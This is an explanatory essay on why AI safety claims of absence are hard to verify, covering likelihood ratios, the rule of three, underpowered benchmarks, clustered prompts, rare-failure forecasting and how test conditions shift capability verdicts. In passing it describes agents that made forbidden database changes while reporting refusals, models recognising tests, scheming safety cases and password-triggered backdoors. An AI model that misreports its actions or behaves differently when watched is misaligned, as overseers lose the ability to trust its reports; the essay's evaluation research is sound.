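# Asymmetric verifiability in AI safety claims and the incentives it creates for evaluators

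## What it means for a safety claim to be easier to check in one direction

A claim is asymmetrically verifiable if it is much easier to show that it is false than that it is true, or the reverse. Many claims about AI safety are like this. For example, a single demonstration would disprove the claim that an AI model cannot help a novice build a biological weapon, but a thousand failed attempts would not prove it, because the next attempt might succeed.

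Developers are the companies that build AI models and usually make the safety claims about them. Evaluators test the models or check the claims, and may work inside or outside the developer. A red team is a group of testers who attack a model to draw out behaviour that its developer wants to prevent. Test results often form part of a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

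An absence claim is a claim that something does not exist or did not happen, for example that a model lacks a capability, that its safeguards have no hole, or that no incident took place. People usually support such a claim with a clean result, meaning a test, audit or search that found no sign of the thing in question. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls alignment, the problem of keeping an AI system's goals and behaviour acceptable to people, "an evidence-of-absence problem". Safety researchers have to show that nobody can make a system do certain things, while most AI researchers set out to show what a system can do.

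### The logical form of an absence claim

"The model can do X" means that there is at least one way of running the model (a prompt, a set of tools, a number of attempts) in which it does X, so one success proves the claim. "The model cannot do X" means that the model fails in every way of running it. One success refutes this claim, but no number of failures proves it while some ways of running the model remain untried.

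In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Karl Popper (1959) restated laws of nature as claims that something does not exist. The conservation of energy becomes "There is no perpetual motion machine", and one accepted report of such a machine would overturn it. Nobody can confirm the law by inspection, because nobody can inspect the whole world. Popper called such statements "unilaterally decidable", since observation can settle them in only one way. "There are white ravens" is also unilaterally decidable, because one white raven would prove it but no number of black ones could refute it. Popper added that the purely logical relations are symmetrical, because each kind of statement is the denial of the other. The asymmetry arises because people observe single events, which can establish that a thing exists but never that it exists nowhere.

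AI test results give a lower bound on what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that completing a task shows a model can do at least that much, but no test can show that it can do no more. Their example is CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common type of memory error in software. A second team, Project Naptime, then gave the same model a better scaffold, the surrounding software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. It exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several, so treating the 5% as a ceiling would have understated its ability by a factor of twenty. Barnett and Thiergart make the same argument about honeypots, staged situations in which a model could do harm apparently unobserved. A honeypot can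 demonstrate misalignment if the model behaves badly, but good behaviour doesn't demonstrate alignment, because a sophisticated model might recognise the test.

Popper's word "accept" matters here too, because a model can score well on a test for reasons that have little to do with the capability being tested. In the extreme case, a look-up table of the test's answers would score perfectly but fail on any other question. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) worry about both false negatives, where testers miss a dangerous capability, and false positives, where they overestimate what the model can do.

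### Why claims that are easy to refute go unrefuted

Institutions readily accept absence claims, and outsiders seldom overturn them, despite how fragile these claims sound. The essay *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually did not explain in their reports why their results, which often looked strong, indicated safety. In a pilot study, Navaie coded ten published alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. Ten papers coded by one person cannot establish a precise rate, but they suggest that outside checks are uncommon.

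One counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something is absent. Refutation can still be hard in practice, because logic does not determine how long the counterexample takes to find, who has the access to look for it, who pays, or whether the finder may publish. Logic does not govern acceptance either, since a board or a regulator can accept a claim after an afternoon's testing. A claim of absence is exposed to refutation only to the extent that somebody is seriously trying to refute it. It helps to distinguish four asymmetries: in logic, in evidence, in cost and access, and in when an error comes to light.

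The asymmetry in evidence concerns how much a result should change a reasonable person's mind, short of proof. This is measured by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe divided by its probability if the system is safe. A ratio of 1 makes the result worthless as evidence. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies this to whether a model can produce some harmful output at all. If a testing procedure wrongly reports success in eliciting the output one time in a hundred, a reproduced success has a likelihood ratio of about 100. A clean run has a ratio close to 1 when the trigger is rare, because a model capable of producing the output would nearly always have passed too.

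This asymmetry does not always hold. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model produces harm on 1% of prompts or 0.5%. By Kaur's formula, a clean run of 520 prompts favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. Even a run with one harmful output favours the lower rate by about 7 to 1, because a model with the higher rate would produce around five. The familiar idea that one failure outweighs any number of passes therefore applies to capabilities but not to common harms.

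Making a safety claim and checking it also differ in cost and access. To report that its tests found no dangerous capability, a developer pays only for the tests it chose to run. An outsider who doubts the report needs the model, time, money and often permission. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the leading developers largely control what gets tested, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators typically get days rather than weeks; Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Serious tests take longer. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Limitations* cites an evaluation of AI research skills in which the human comparison group alone spent more than 568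 hours on seven tasks.

Uninvited researchers have it worse because, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), they risk losing their access or receiving legal threats. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recounts that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for a safe harbour, a legal protection for good-faith testing. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their labs with "employee-like" privileges, though Kalkar and colleagues already see tension over what those evaluators may publish. Counterexamples are hard to find, but once somebody has one, checking it can be as easy as running the prompt again.

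The remaining asymmetry is in when and how errors surface. An evaluation can declare an unsafe system safe (a false clearance) or a safe system unsafe (a false alarm). Nobody can assume that errors run in only one direction, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges it unclear whether current chemical and biological evaluations understate or overstate the risk. After a false clearance, the system goes into use, where the flaw may become apparent, possibly through the harm that the test was meant to prevent. Kaur gives the example of thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects, from a period when regulators took the lack of adverse events in small trials as evidence of safety.

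A false alarm keeps the system out of use, so nobody gains the experience that would expose the mistake. Medicine has a rough parallel in streptokinase, a clot-dissolving drug. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes 24 trials of this kind of treatment after heart attacks, only five of which showed a statistically significant benefit. Pooled together, the trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths, but doctors had long failed to appreciate what the drug could do. AI has a counterweight that streptokinase lacked, because a developer whose product is held back by a false alarm has the model, the money and the motive to contest it immediately. Hardly anyone has all three when the error is a false clearance, so before release, alarms probably get more scrutiny than clearances.

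### Two slogans

Some negative claims can be proved, despite the saying that you cannot prove a negative. Someone who searches every corner of a small, closed room can establish that there is no cat in it, provided that the cat cannot slip behind the searcher and the searcher would recognise a cat. Popper allowed for this, since a statement about a finite class of things in a definite place and time amounts to a list of single statements, all of which a person can check with enough patience.

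We can sometimes prove a claim about infinitely many cases without checking each one. For example, a program that squares a whole number and adds one never returns a negative number, because squares are never negative. But this proof assumes that the computer can store whole numbers of any size. In a language such as Java, which stores ordinary whole numbers in 32 bits, the square of 46,341 is too large to fit and wraps round to a negative number, so the program returns a negative result.

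Neither route is available for a general-purpose AI model. Its possible inputs are finite but far too numerous to test. A prompt of 1,000 tokens (word fragments), drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can take 10^5000 forms, even before anyone adds tools or further training. Nor does anyone have a description of the model from which to deduce what it will never do, as one can with the squaring program. Navaie concludes that no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance for such systems. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises a related objection to Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden goals while deceiving its overseers. The tests observed behaviour on particular tasks, but the claim was that the model lacked an underlying ability.

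"Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is right about weak searches and wrong about strong ones. The strength of a search depends on its detection rate, the probability that it finds the thing if the thing is there. Altman and Bland give the example of a trial that compared two treatments for bleeding veins. A calculation had called for 1,800 patients, but the researchers enrolled 100, found no significant difference, and concluded that the treatments were equally effective. The trial had a 5% chance of detecting a worthwhile difference. By the usual convention, a trial also has a 5% chance of reporting a significant difference when there is none. A negative result was therefore 95% probable whether the treatments differed by a worthwhile amount or not at all, so the likelihood ratio was 1 and the trial supplied no evidence on that question.

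With a 90% detection rate, the same negative result would have been good evidence of absence, because it would have been more than nine times as probable if there was no difference than if there was one. It follows from probability theory that if finding something would have been evidence that it is present, then looking and not finding it is at least slight evidence that it is absent. The slogan is best taken as a warning to ask how good the search was.

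### Which claims have which asymmetries

Safety reports mix several kinds of statement that sound alike.

| Claim | Logic | Evidence | Cost and access | When an error shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The model cannot do X" | One success refutes it, no number of failures proves it | A success weighs heavily, a failure little unless testers tried hard | Challengers need the model, tools and time | When somebody finds the right method, perhaps in use |
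| "The testers found nothing" | None: full test records settle it either way | Weak or strong, depending on the detection rate | Developer and testers hold the records | At once for a reader of the records; later for anyone who inferred safety |
| "No incident occurred" | None, given a fixed period and complete records | Silence weighs little where detection is poor | The developer holds most of the logs | When a victim, employee or investigator comes forward |
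| "The risk is acceptably low" | No single event settles it either way | A clean record can weigh heavily if the harm would be common | Challengers need data on use as well as the model | Slowly, over many cases |

"The testers found nothing" is easy to misread. It is a report that can be checked, and it can be true, but a reader may take it to mean "there is nothing to find," which is an open-ended claim of absence.

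A developer can argue that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, or that its risk is acceptable in spite of them. The second argument has become more prominent. The essay *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI moved from the first to the second for biological weapons. They now say that their strongest models might give extremists substantial help, but that classifiers, programs that screen a model's output, block that help. This replaces the claim that a capability is absent with other absence claims, namely that nobody will get past the classifiers and that no extremist will steal the model.

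### Balanced resolution

An evaluation has balanced resolution if evaluators can reach and publish either verdict, and if others can later show either verdict wrong with comparable effort. It falls short if nobody said beforehand which result would count as unsafe, or if the developer can block an unfavourable report and publish a favourable one. It also falls short if an evaluator can raise an alarm over one unrepeated transcript and keep the transcript secret, because the developer then can't examine the evidence.

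Balance in this sense allows one verdict to come up more often than the other, or one error to count for more. For biological weapons, a government may well prefer ten false alarms to one false clearance. It can then set the threshold to reflect that preference and say openly that it has done so, which is better than leaving the outcome to whoever can look for evidence more easily.

Evaluators can make a safety claim easier to confirm by narrowing it, though nothing removes the logical asymmetry. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an independent verifier's finding should hold only for a stated version, use and set of conditions, with a fresh review when the developer deploys an updated version. The claim "This version, with these tools, failed these 200 tasks over 300 hours of attempts" covers a finite set of attempts, so someone with the logs can confirm or refute it. The result is only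 evidence about a 201st task, and the strength of that evidence depends on the detection rate.

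## How much a clean test result proves

AdvBench, a widely used benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), contains 520 harmful requests. A model that refuses all of them may never comply with such requests, but a model that complies with one in a thousand would probably refuse all 520 too. The value of a clean result depends mainly on how rare the harm is relative to the number of trials.

### The rule of three

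Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to each prompt with probability p, independently of its other answers. It will get through n prompts without a harmful answer with probability (1 − p)^n. If the harm rate is 1 in 100, the model would get through 520 prompts only 0.5% of the time, so a clean result makes that rate hard to believe. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, it would get through them 59% of the time.

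The usual upper bound is the failure rate p at which n prompts would all come back clean just 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for doctors in 1983. For 520 clean prompts, the exact bound is 0.57%, or 1 in 174.

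A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a serious complication can therefore rule out a complication rate above about 3%, but not a rate of 2%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged doctors to remember this whenever they read of a complication rate of zero. Testers can also use the rule to decide how many runs they need. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for the reliability of AI agents, calls for a few hundred runs in each condition before anyone claims that the probability of damage is below 1%.

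The bound is not a best guess, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds to be on the safe side can cause problems in later calculations. Someone who entered 0.57% for each of ten harms would plan for a total of nearly 6%, even though the testers had seen none of them.

### The likelihood ratio of a clean result

Evaluators usually need the likelihood ratio to compare the possibilities that a model is unsafe or safe. If an unsafe model has harm rate u and a safe one has rate s, n clean trials give a likelihood ratio of ((1 − u)/(1 − s))^n. Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds. If u is 1 in 1,000 and s is half that, 520 clean prompts give a ratio of 0.77, which would lower an evaluator's probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to about 44%.

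For small rates the ratio is close to e^(−n(u − s)), so a harm that is ten times rarer needs ten times as many trials. Kaur works out the numbers for a safe model with half the harm rate of the unsafe one. Recalculating them from the formula gives the same figures:

| Harm rate if unsafe | Clean trials to halve the odds that it is unsafe | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold | To keep false clearances below 5% |
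|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 | 299,572 |

The largest of the eight benchmarks Kaur reviewed has 2,100 questions. That is enough for everything in the first row, but only enough to halve the odds in the second.

The relevant column depends on how much worse a false clearance is than a false alarm. An evaluator who starts from even odds that the model is dangerous, and thinks a false clearance is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, should release the model only if the evidence cuts those odds at least a hundredfold. If the evaluator thinks it is ten times as bad, a tenfold cut is enough.

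Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as the most that anyone could feasibly run. At that size, a clean result can't even halve the odds once the unsafe rate falls below about 1.4 × 10^−5, or 1 in 72,000, and it can't cut them a hundredfold once the rate falls below about 1 in 11,000. The figure of 100,000 is an assumption about budgets. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected over three million answers from each of five small models, but they asked 313 questions 10,000 times each, which is far from three million independent trials. Even thirty times as many independent trials would make the limits only thirty times lower.

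At higher failure rates, a clean run can be stronger evidence than a failure. Take 520 prompts again, and write x for n(u − s). A clean run favours the safe model by e^x to 1. A run with exactly one harmful answer favours the unsafe model by about 2e^(−x) to 1. The factor of 2 comes from the unsafe model being twice as likely to fail on any given prompt, and the factor of e^(−x) comes from the other 519 prompts being clean. The two runs are equally strong evidence when x is half of ln 2, which puts the unsafe model's failure rate at 1.33 × 10^−3, or 1 in 750. Above that rate, the clean run is stronger evidence.

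This reversal is modest. At 1 in 750, both results are weak evidence, each favouring one side by only 1.4 to 1. Above 1 in 375, a single failure in 520 prompts is evidence for the safer model, as in the earlier comparison of 1% with 0.5%. So a clean run outweighs a failure that counts against the model only between those two rates.

### Sharper searches and larger ones

The same formula works for any kind of search, including a red team that changes its approach as it learns. The detection rate and the probability that the search reports harm in an acceptable model replace the two harm rates. Suppose these are 0.9 and 0.1. A clean result then has a probability of 0.1 if the model is unsafe and 0.9 if it is safe, so it favours safety by 9 to 1. Kaur measures this in bits, where each bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe, so 9 to 1 is 3.17 bits. A benchmark for a harm with a rate of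 1 in 1,000 would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence as that one search.

Suppose the search reports harm in 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones. This might happen if the program that scores the answers flagged ordinary chemistry as dangerous. One clean campaign then favours safety by only 1.5 to 1. Five clean campaigns favour it by 7.6 to 1, which is still weaker evidence than one clean campaign of the more accurate kind. If both figures were 90%, a clean result would provide no evidence of safety.

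These illustrative figures show why the attack success rate, the share of attacks that work, is hard to interpret by itself. A high rate may mean that the search is good at exposing unsafe models, or that it flags nearly everything as harmful. Evaluators can measure the detection rate by running the search on a model known to be unsafe, but Kaur finds that laboratories almost never publish the result.

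Running more trials also can't make up for a scorer that misses the harm. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, gave AI agents office tasks and compared the databases before and after each run. Models from one family made a forbidden change while saying they had refused to make it. Anyone who graded those runs from the transcripts would have recorded safe refusals.

If an expert tries 100 prompts, choosing each based on the last answer, they should be counted as one campaign rather than 100 trials. Repeating the campaign multiplies the evidence only if the repeats can fail for different reasons. If the red team misses 10% of unsafe models because it doesn't know a certain technique, it will miss the same models next time, and a second clean result will add almost nothing to the first.

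### Setting a pass mark in advance

Regulators and developers often need a yes-or-no answer about whether a model has a dangerous capability. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), frames the question as a one-sided statistical test. The evaluator picks a threshold in advance, such as a 1% success rate, and presumes that the model is at or above it. The evaluator drops that presumption only if the model succeeds so rarely that a model at the threshold would have at most a 5% chance of succeeding that rarely. The test is one-sided because only a rate that is too high would matter.

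If the evaluator allows no successes, the rule of three applies again, and a threshold of 1% requires 299 trials. Seeing no successes in 100 trials is not enough, since a model at the threshold would produce that result 37% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting no dangerous capability were underpowered, meaning too small for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

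Small tests also produce false alarms. A model with a true rate of 0.1%, ten times better than required, would fail the 299-trial test about a quarter of the time. With 473 trials, the evaluator could allow one success at the same 5% risk of a false clearance, and the same model would fail only about 8% of the time. So a developer with a safe model also benefits from a larger test.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also describe a sequential test, in which the evaluator updates the likelihood ratio after every trial and stops once it crosses a preset limit. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average. But it still needs at least as many clean trials as the rule of three requires. Any stopping rule that cleared models after 200 clean trials would clear a model at the 1% threshold at least 13% of the time.

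Testing for many capabilities at once requires still more clean trials. If a model sits exactly at the threshold for ten independent capabilities, and each test carries a 5% risk of a false clearance, the chance of at least one false clearance is 40%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by ten, which raises the number of clean trials needed for each capability from 299 to 528. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also give a version of the less strict Simes correction.

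Showing that a new model is safer than the old one takes far more data. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 23%. Those prompts can support a claim that one model's harm rate is below 1%, but they are little use for showing that the rate is lower than the old model's.

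### When 520 prompts are not 520 trials

All these calculations assume independent trials, but benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template or paraphrase the same request. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next. In the extreme case, if 520 prompts came from 20 templates and the model refused either all or none of the prompts from each template, the test would amount to 20 trials, and the upper bound would be 14% rather than 0.57%.

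Statisticians usually correct for milder clustering by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per cluster and ρ measures how closely outcomes within a cluster agree. With 25 prompts per cluster and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 520 prompts then carry about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to roughly 2%. Kaur calls this a first approximation and recommends a statistical model that represents the clusters directly.

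Asking the same question repeatedly also creates clusters. In 2023, Anthropic drew five answers from Claude 2 to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. Readers can use this to estimate how many prompts can produce a harmful answer, but not how many answers are harmful, because the report does not give the number of bad answers among the 1,640. Developers also count in different units. According to *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), one OpenAI result counted repeated runs of a single task, while an Anthropic result counted tasks on which the model had 30 attempts each. A report of "0%" with no denominator may be a small nonzero rate rounded down.

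Repeating a test is still worthwhile because it finds failures that a single run misses. In Khurdi's 2,128 runs, no combination of model and task caused damage every time. Among 13 combinations that did cause damage in the first group of models, a single run would have come back clean 80% of the time. The most capable model in the study, Claude Opus 4.6, caused damage on only one of the 20 tasks, in 5 of 32 runs. An evaluator would have needed 18 runs of that task for a 95% chance of seeing damage. The samples are small, and in a second group of five combinations, a single run would have come back clean 58% of the time.

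Angell and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of their 313 harmful questions when it answered each one once, choosing the most likely next word at every step. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each question, it answered 74% of the questions harmfully at least once. An automated judge scored the answers, and if it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, that alone would make 63% of the questions appear to have received a harmful answer. But the same judge flagged harmful answers to only 18% of the questions for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so scoring errors probably don't account for most of the rise.

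### Test inputs and real use

A clean test result puts no limit on the harm a model could do in use unless something links its behaviour on the test to its behaviour in use. The model might fail on a kind of request that is very rare in the test but makes up most of what users send. It might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. But most of those queries were ordinary, and the benchmarks imitate attackers, so the benchmark prompts could still be close to real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

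Even small changes in wording can affect a test's result. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each of their questions 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. They estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to one question, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, roughly once in a million tries, but would do so 19% of the time for the worst of the 25 rewrites. A tester who used only the original wording would almost certainly have recorded a clean result.

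Deployed agents may also get more attempts than they had in the test, and may keep their progress when an attempt fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a Google DeepMind evaluation in which a model had to complete a four-stage task. The testers started the model ten times at each stage, and it failed all 40 times. Suppose a developer wants 97.5% confidence that the model has at most a 1% chance of finishing the whole task within a given number of attempts, counting each try at a stage as one attempt. The 40 failures support that claim for at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the model back to the beginning, but for only 10 if it keeps the stages it has passed.

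Both figures depend on the assumptions that the model is no more likely to succeed in use than from the starting points the testers prepared, and that its failures have no common cause. If one missing piece of knowledge explains all 40 failures, a user who supplies it could change the odds at every stage.

### What engineers already knew about extreme reliability

Engineers faced the same arithmetic when computers began to control aircraft. A commonly quoted requirement for airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how much a period of flawless testing could support a claim of such reliability.

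Suppose software fails at an unknown constant rate λ, so that it survives t hours with probability e^(−λt). If an observer starts with no view about λ and sees no failure in t₀ hours, each possible rate gets a weight proportional to e^(−λt₀). Averaging over the rates gives a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) that the software will survive another t hours. After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. An even chance of surviving another billion hours would require a billion hours of observation without a failure, or about 114,000 years.

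Any confidence beyond that must come from evidence or beliefs other than the test result. If an observer has tested a system for only a thousand hours and gives it an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, they must have more or less believed that before the test. A good track record helps less than one might expect. If a development method has succeeded on all n earlier projects, and the observer started with no view of its merits, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still about 8%, even if the eleventh project really is like the others.

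Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) for a system that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers could expect to wait over a million years for one copy to fail, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. If a system needs only one input a day and testers can try ten a second, the expected wait for one copy falls to 1.3 years.

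A developer can test a language model faster by running thousands of copies at once, but users run thousands of copies too. By the rule of three, a developer who wants 95% confidence that the next N requests will produce, on average, no more than one harmful answer needs about 3N trials with no harmful answers. For a service that answers a billion requests a day, covering one day would take about three billion such trials.

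### Forecasting rare failures from common ones

Testers might be able to forecast rare failures by measuring more common ones and extending the trend. Experiments can show that such a forecasting rule is wrong where failures are common, but they can't show that it is right where failures are too rare to observe. Butler and Finelli examined an early version of this idea. Engineers hoped that if separate teams wrote several versions of a program, the versions would fail independently, so that two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the versions actually failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal the mistake. When researchers tested the assumption on 27 versions of a program that failed often enough to study, they found far more simultaneous failures than independence would allow.

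*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a better-tested method, which uses information that a simple count of refusals leaves out. A model may refuse two prompts in a test even though it would answer one of them harmfully once in a thousand tries and the other once in a billion. Jones and colleagues measure the probability of a harmful answer to each prompt, often directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to words. They then take the ten prompts with the highest values and convert each probability p to −ln(−ln p). On that scale, statistical theory predicts that the extreme values of many distributions will rise in roughly a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They extend the line to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts.

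They checked the forecasts against larger, held-back sets of prompts asking for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Across sets of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, the forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, the figure was 86%. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts of which 72% fell within a factor of ten, the rest were wrong by a factor of more than a thousand on average.

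This is evidence that testers can sometimes extrapolate correctly beyond their data. It covers deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, where the prompts come from the same source and users don't adapt to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold at billions of prompts, but a test of 1,000 would have to be extrapolated a millionfold to get there, and the result would be too expensive to check. Butler and Finelli's objection then applies again.

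Other researchers estimate the rare probabilities directly, with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make it more likely to cause harm and collect answers from the altered version. They weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it, compared with the altered one. With 500 samples they can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answers. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unaltered and use more of their samples on partial answers that seem to be heading towards harm. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion by breaking one rare event into a chain of more likely steps.

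These methods avoid Kaur's limit, which applies to counting failures in ordinary samples. But they need access to a model's internals, which most outside evaluators lack, and their lowest estimates are hard to verify. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per question. By the rule of three, a clean run of that size is consistent with both a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and a rate of 1 in a billion.

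Forecasts of this kind also assume that the worst failures are extreme versions of milder ones already found in the test. That is plausible for requests that a model usually refuses but occasionally answers. It would not hold for a model secretly trained to misbehave only when it sees a particular password. Prompts without the password might all be equally far from triggering the misbehavior, so the ten riskiest prompts in the test would reveal nothing about it.

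## "The model cannot do this": claims that a capability is absent

A developer who claims that a model cannot do something needs to say under what conditions. The answer can depend on the model's tools, its computing budget, the number of attempts it gets, the skill of its user, and whether anyone has trained it further or removed its tendency to refuse. The claim also needs an end date, because users keep finding better methods after release. No one can test the claim that "the model cannot help with biology" until someone specifies these details. A testable version would be that a model with a web browser and ten attempts will not enable a biology graduate to complete a specific procedure this year.

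Developers' safety policies specify some of what a claim that a model lacks a capability leaves out. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if it helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the whole process on its own. Anthropic similarly distinguishes CB-1, which covers people with basic technical training and known chemical and biological weapons, from CB-2, which covers well-resourced teams and novel weapons. These definitions specify the user and the task, but testers still choose the budget, the tools and the number of attempts.

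### How test conditions change the verdict

In one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the conclusion depends on how testers count refusals. The model answered 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how behind biological weapons. OpenAI set the threshold at 80%, the score experts get when their most common answer to each question is used. Astra gave 38 right answers, 6 wrong answers and 16 refusals, so it scored 63% with refusals counted as wrong and 90% with refusals counted as right. If it had got the refused questions right as often as the others, it would have scored about 86%. OpenAI was probably correct to treat the model as above the threshold, but a less careful tester could have used the 63% to report that it fell short.

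The number of attempts can matter even more. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, published in June 2025, Stein-Perlman writes that Google DeepMind gave a model one attempt at each task in its only test of AI research ability and reported a score of about 0.15. The score rose to about 0.72 when DeepMind recalculated it to allow several attempts. A model that succeeds on 10% of single attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 96% chance in thirty. A July 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found that Anthropic allowed 30 attempts on some hacking exercises and OpenAI allowed 12, but that OpenAI often allowed only one on tests of AI self-improvement.

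The right number of attempts to allow the model depends on the user. A hacker can run thirty exploits and keep the one that works, but someone who can't tell a good laboratory protocol from a bad one gains much less from having thirty of them.

Two teams can also get very different results from the same model. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6, while the independent evaluator METR had measured 0.51. Anthropic's score for the next model, Sonnet 3.7, was 0.24, so the gap between the teams was ten times the apparent gap between the models. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but Stein-Perlman suspects that Anthropic's score was lower because its elicitation was weaker, and thinks it should have explained the difference.

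Astra's hacking tests are a more recent example. Irregular, a security company, tested the model without access to the public internet and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts gave it web access, up to 64 helper agents and much more time. After 29 hours it broke into a browser build that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. The two teams may have meant different things by "hardened", so time and tools may not explain the whole difference. Still, a developer with only Irregular's results could have reported in good faith that Astra couldn't break hardened software.

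Limiting a model's tools, time or attempts seldom raises its best score, so cutting back on testing makes it easier to support a claim that the model lacks a capability. A developer wants a high score on an ordinary benchmark and will put in the work to get one. On a test of dangerous capabilities, a low score is more convenient for the developer, and the method that takes the least effort tends to produce one.

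### From failed tasks to a missing capability

To get from "the model failed our tasks" to "the model lacks the capability", a developer needs four premises:

1. The tasks stand for the capability.
2. The testers drew out the best performance the model could give.
3. The model tried.
4. Somebody fixed the threshold before seeing the score.

Failing a task shows that a model lacks a capability only if the capability requires being able to do that task. Anthropic used this reasoning for a set of hacking exercises, arguing that a model without the skills they tested was unlikely to carry out attacks alone or to help experts much. OpenAI made a similar argument about predicting how mutations change a human protein. This is a narrower problem than designing something new, so a model that does it badly probably can't do the harder design work either.

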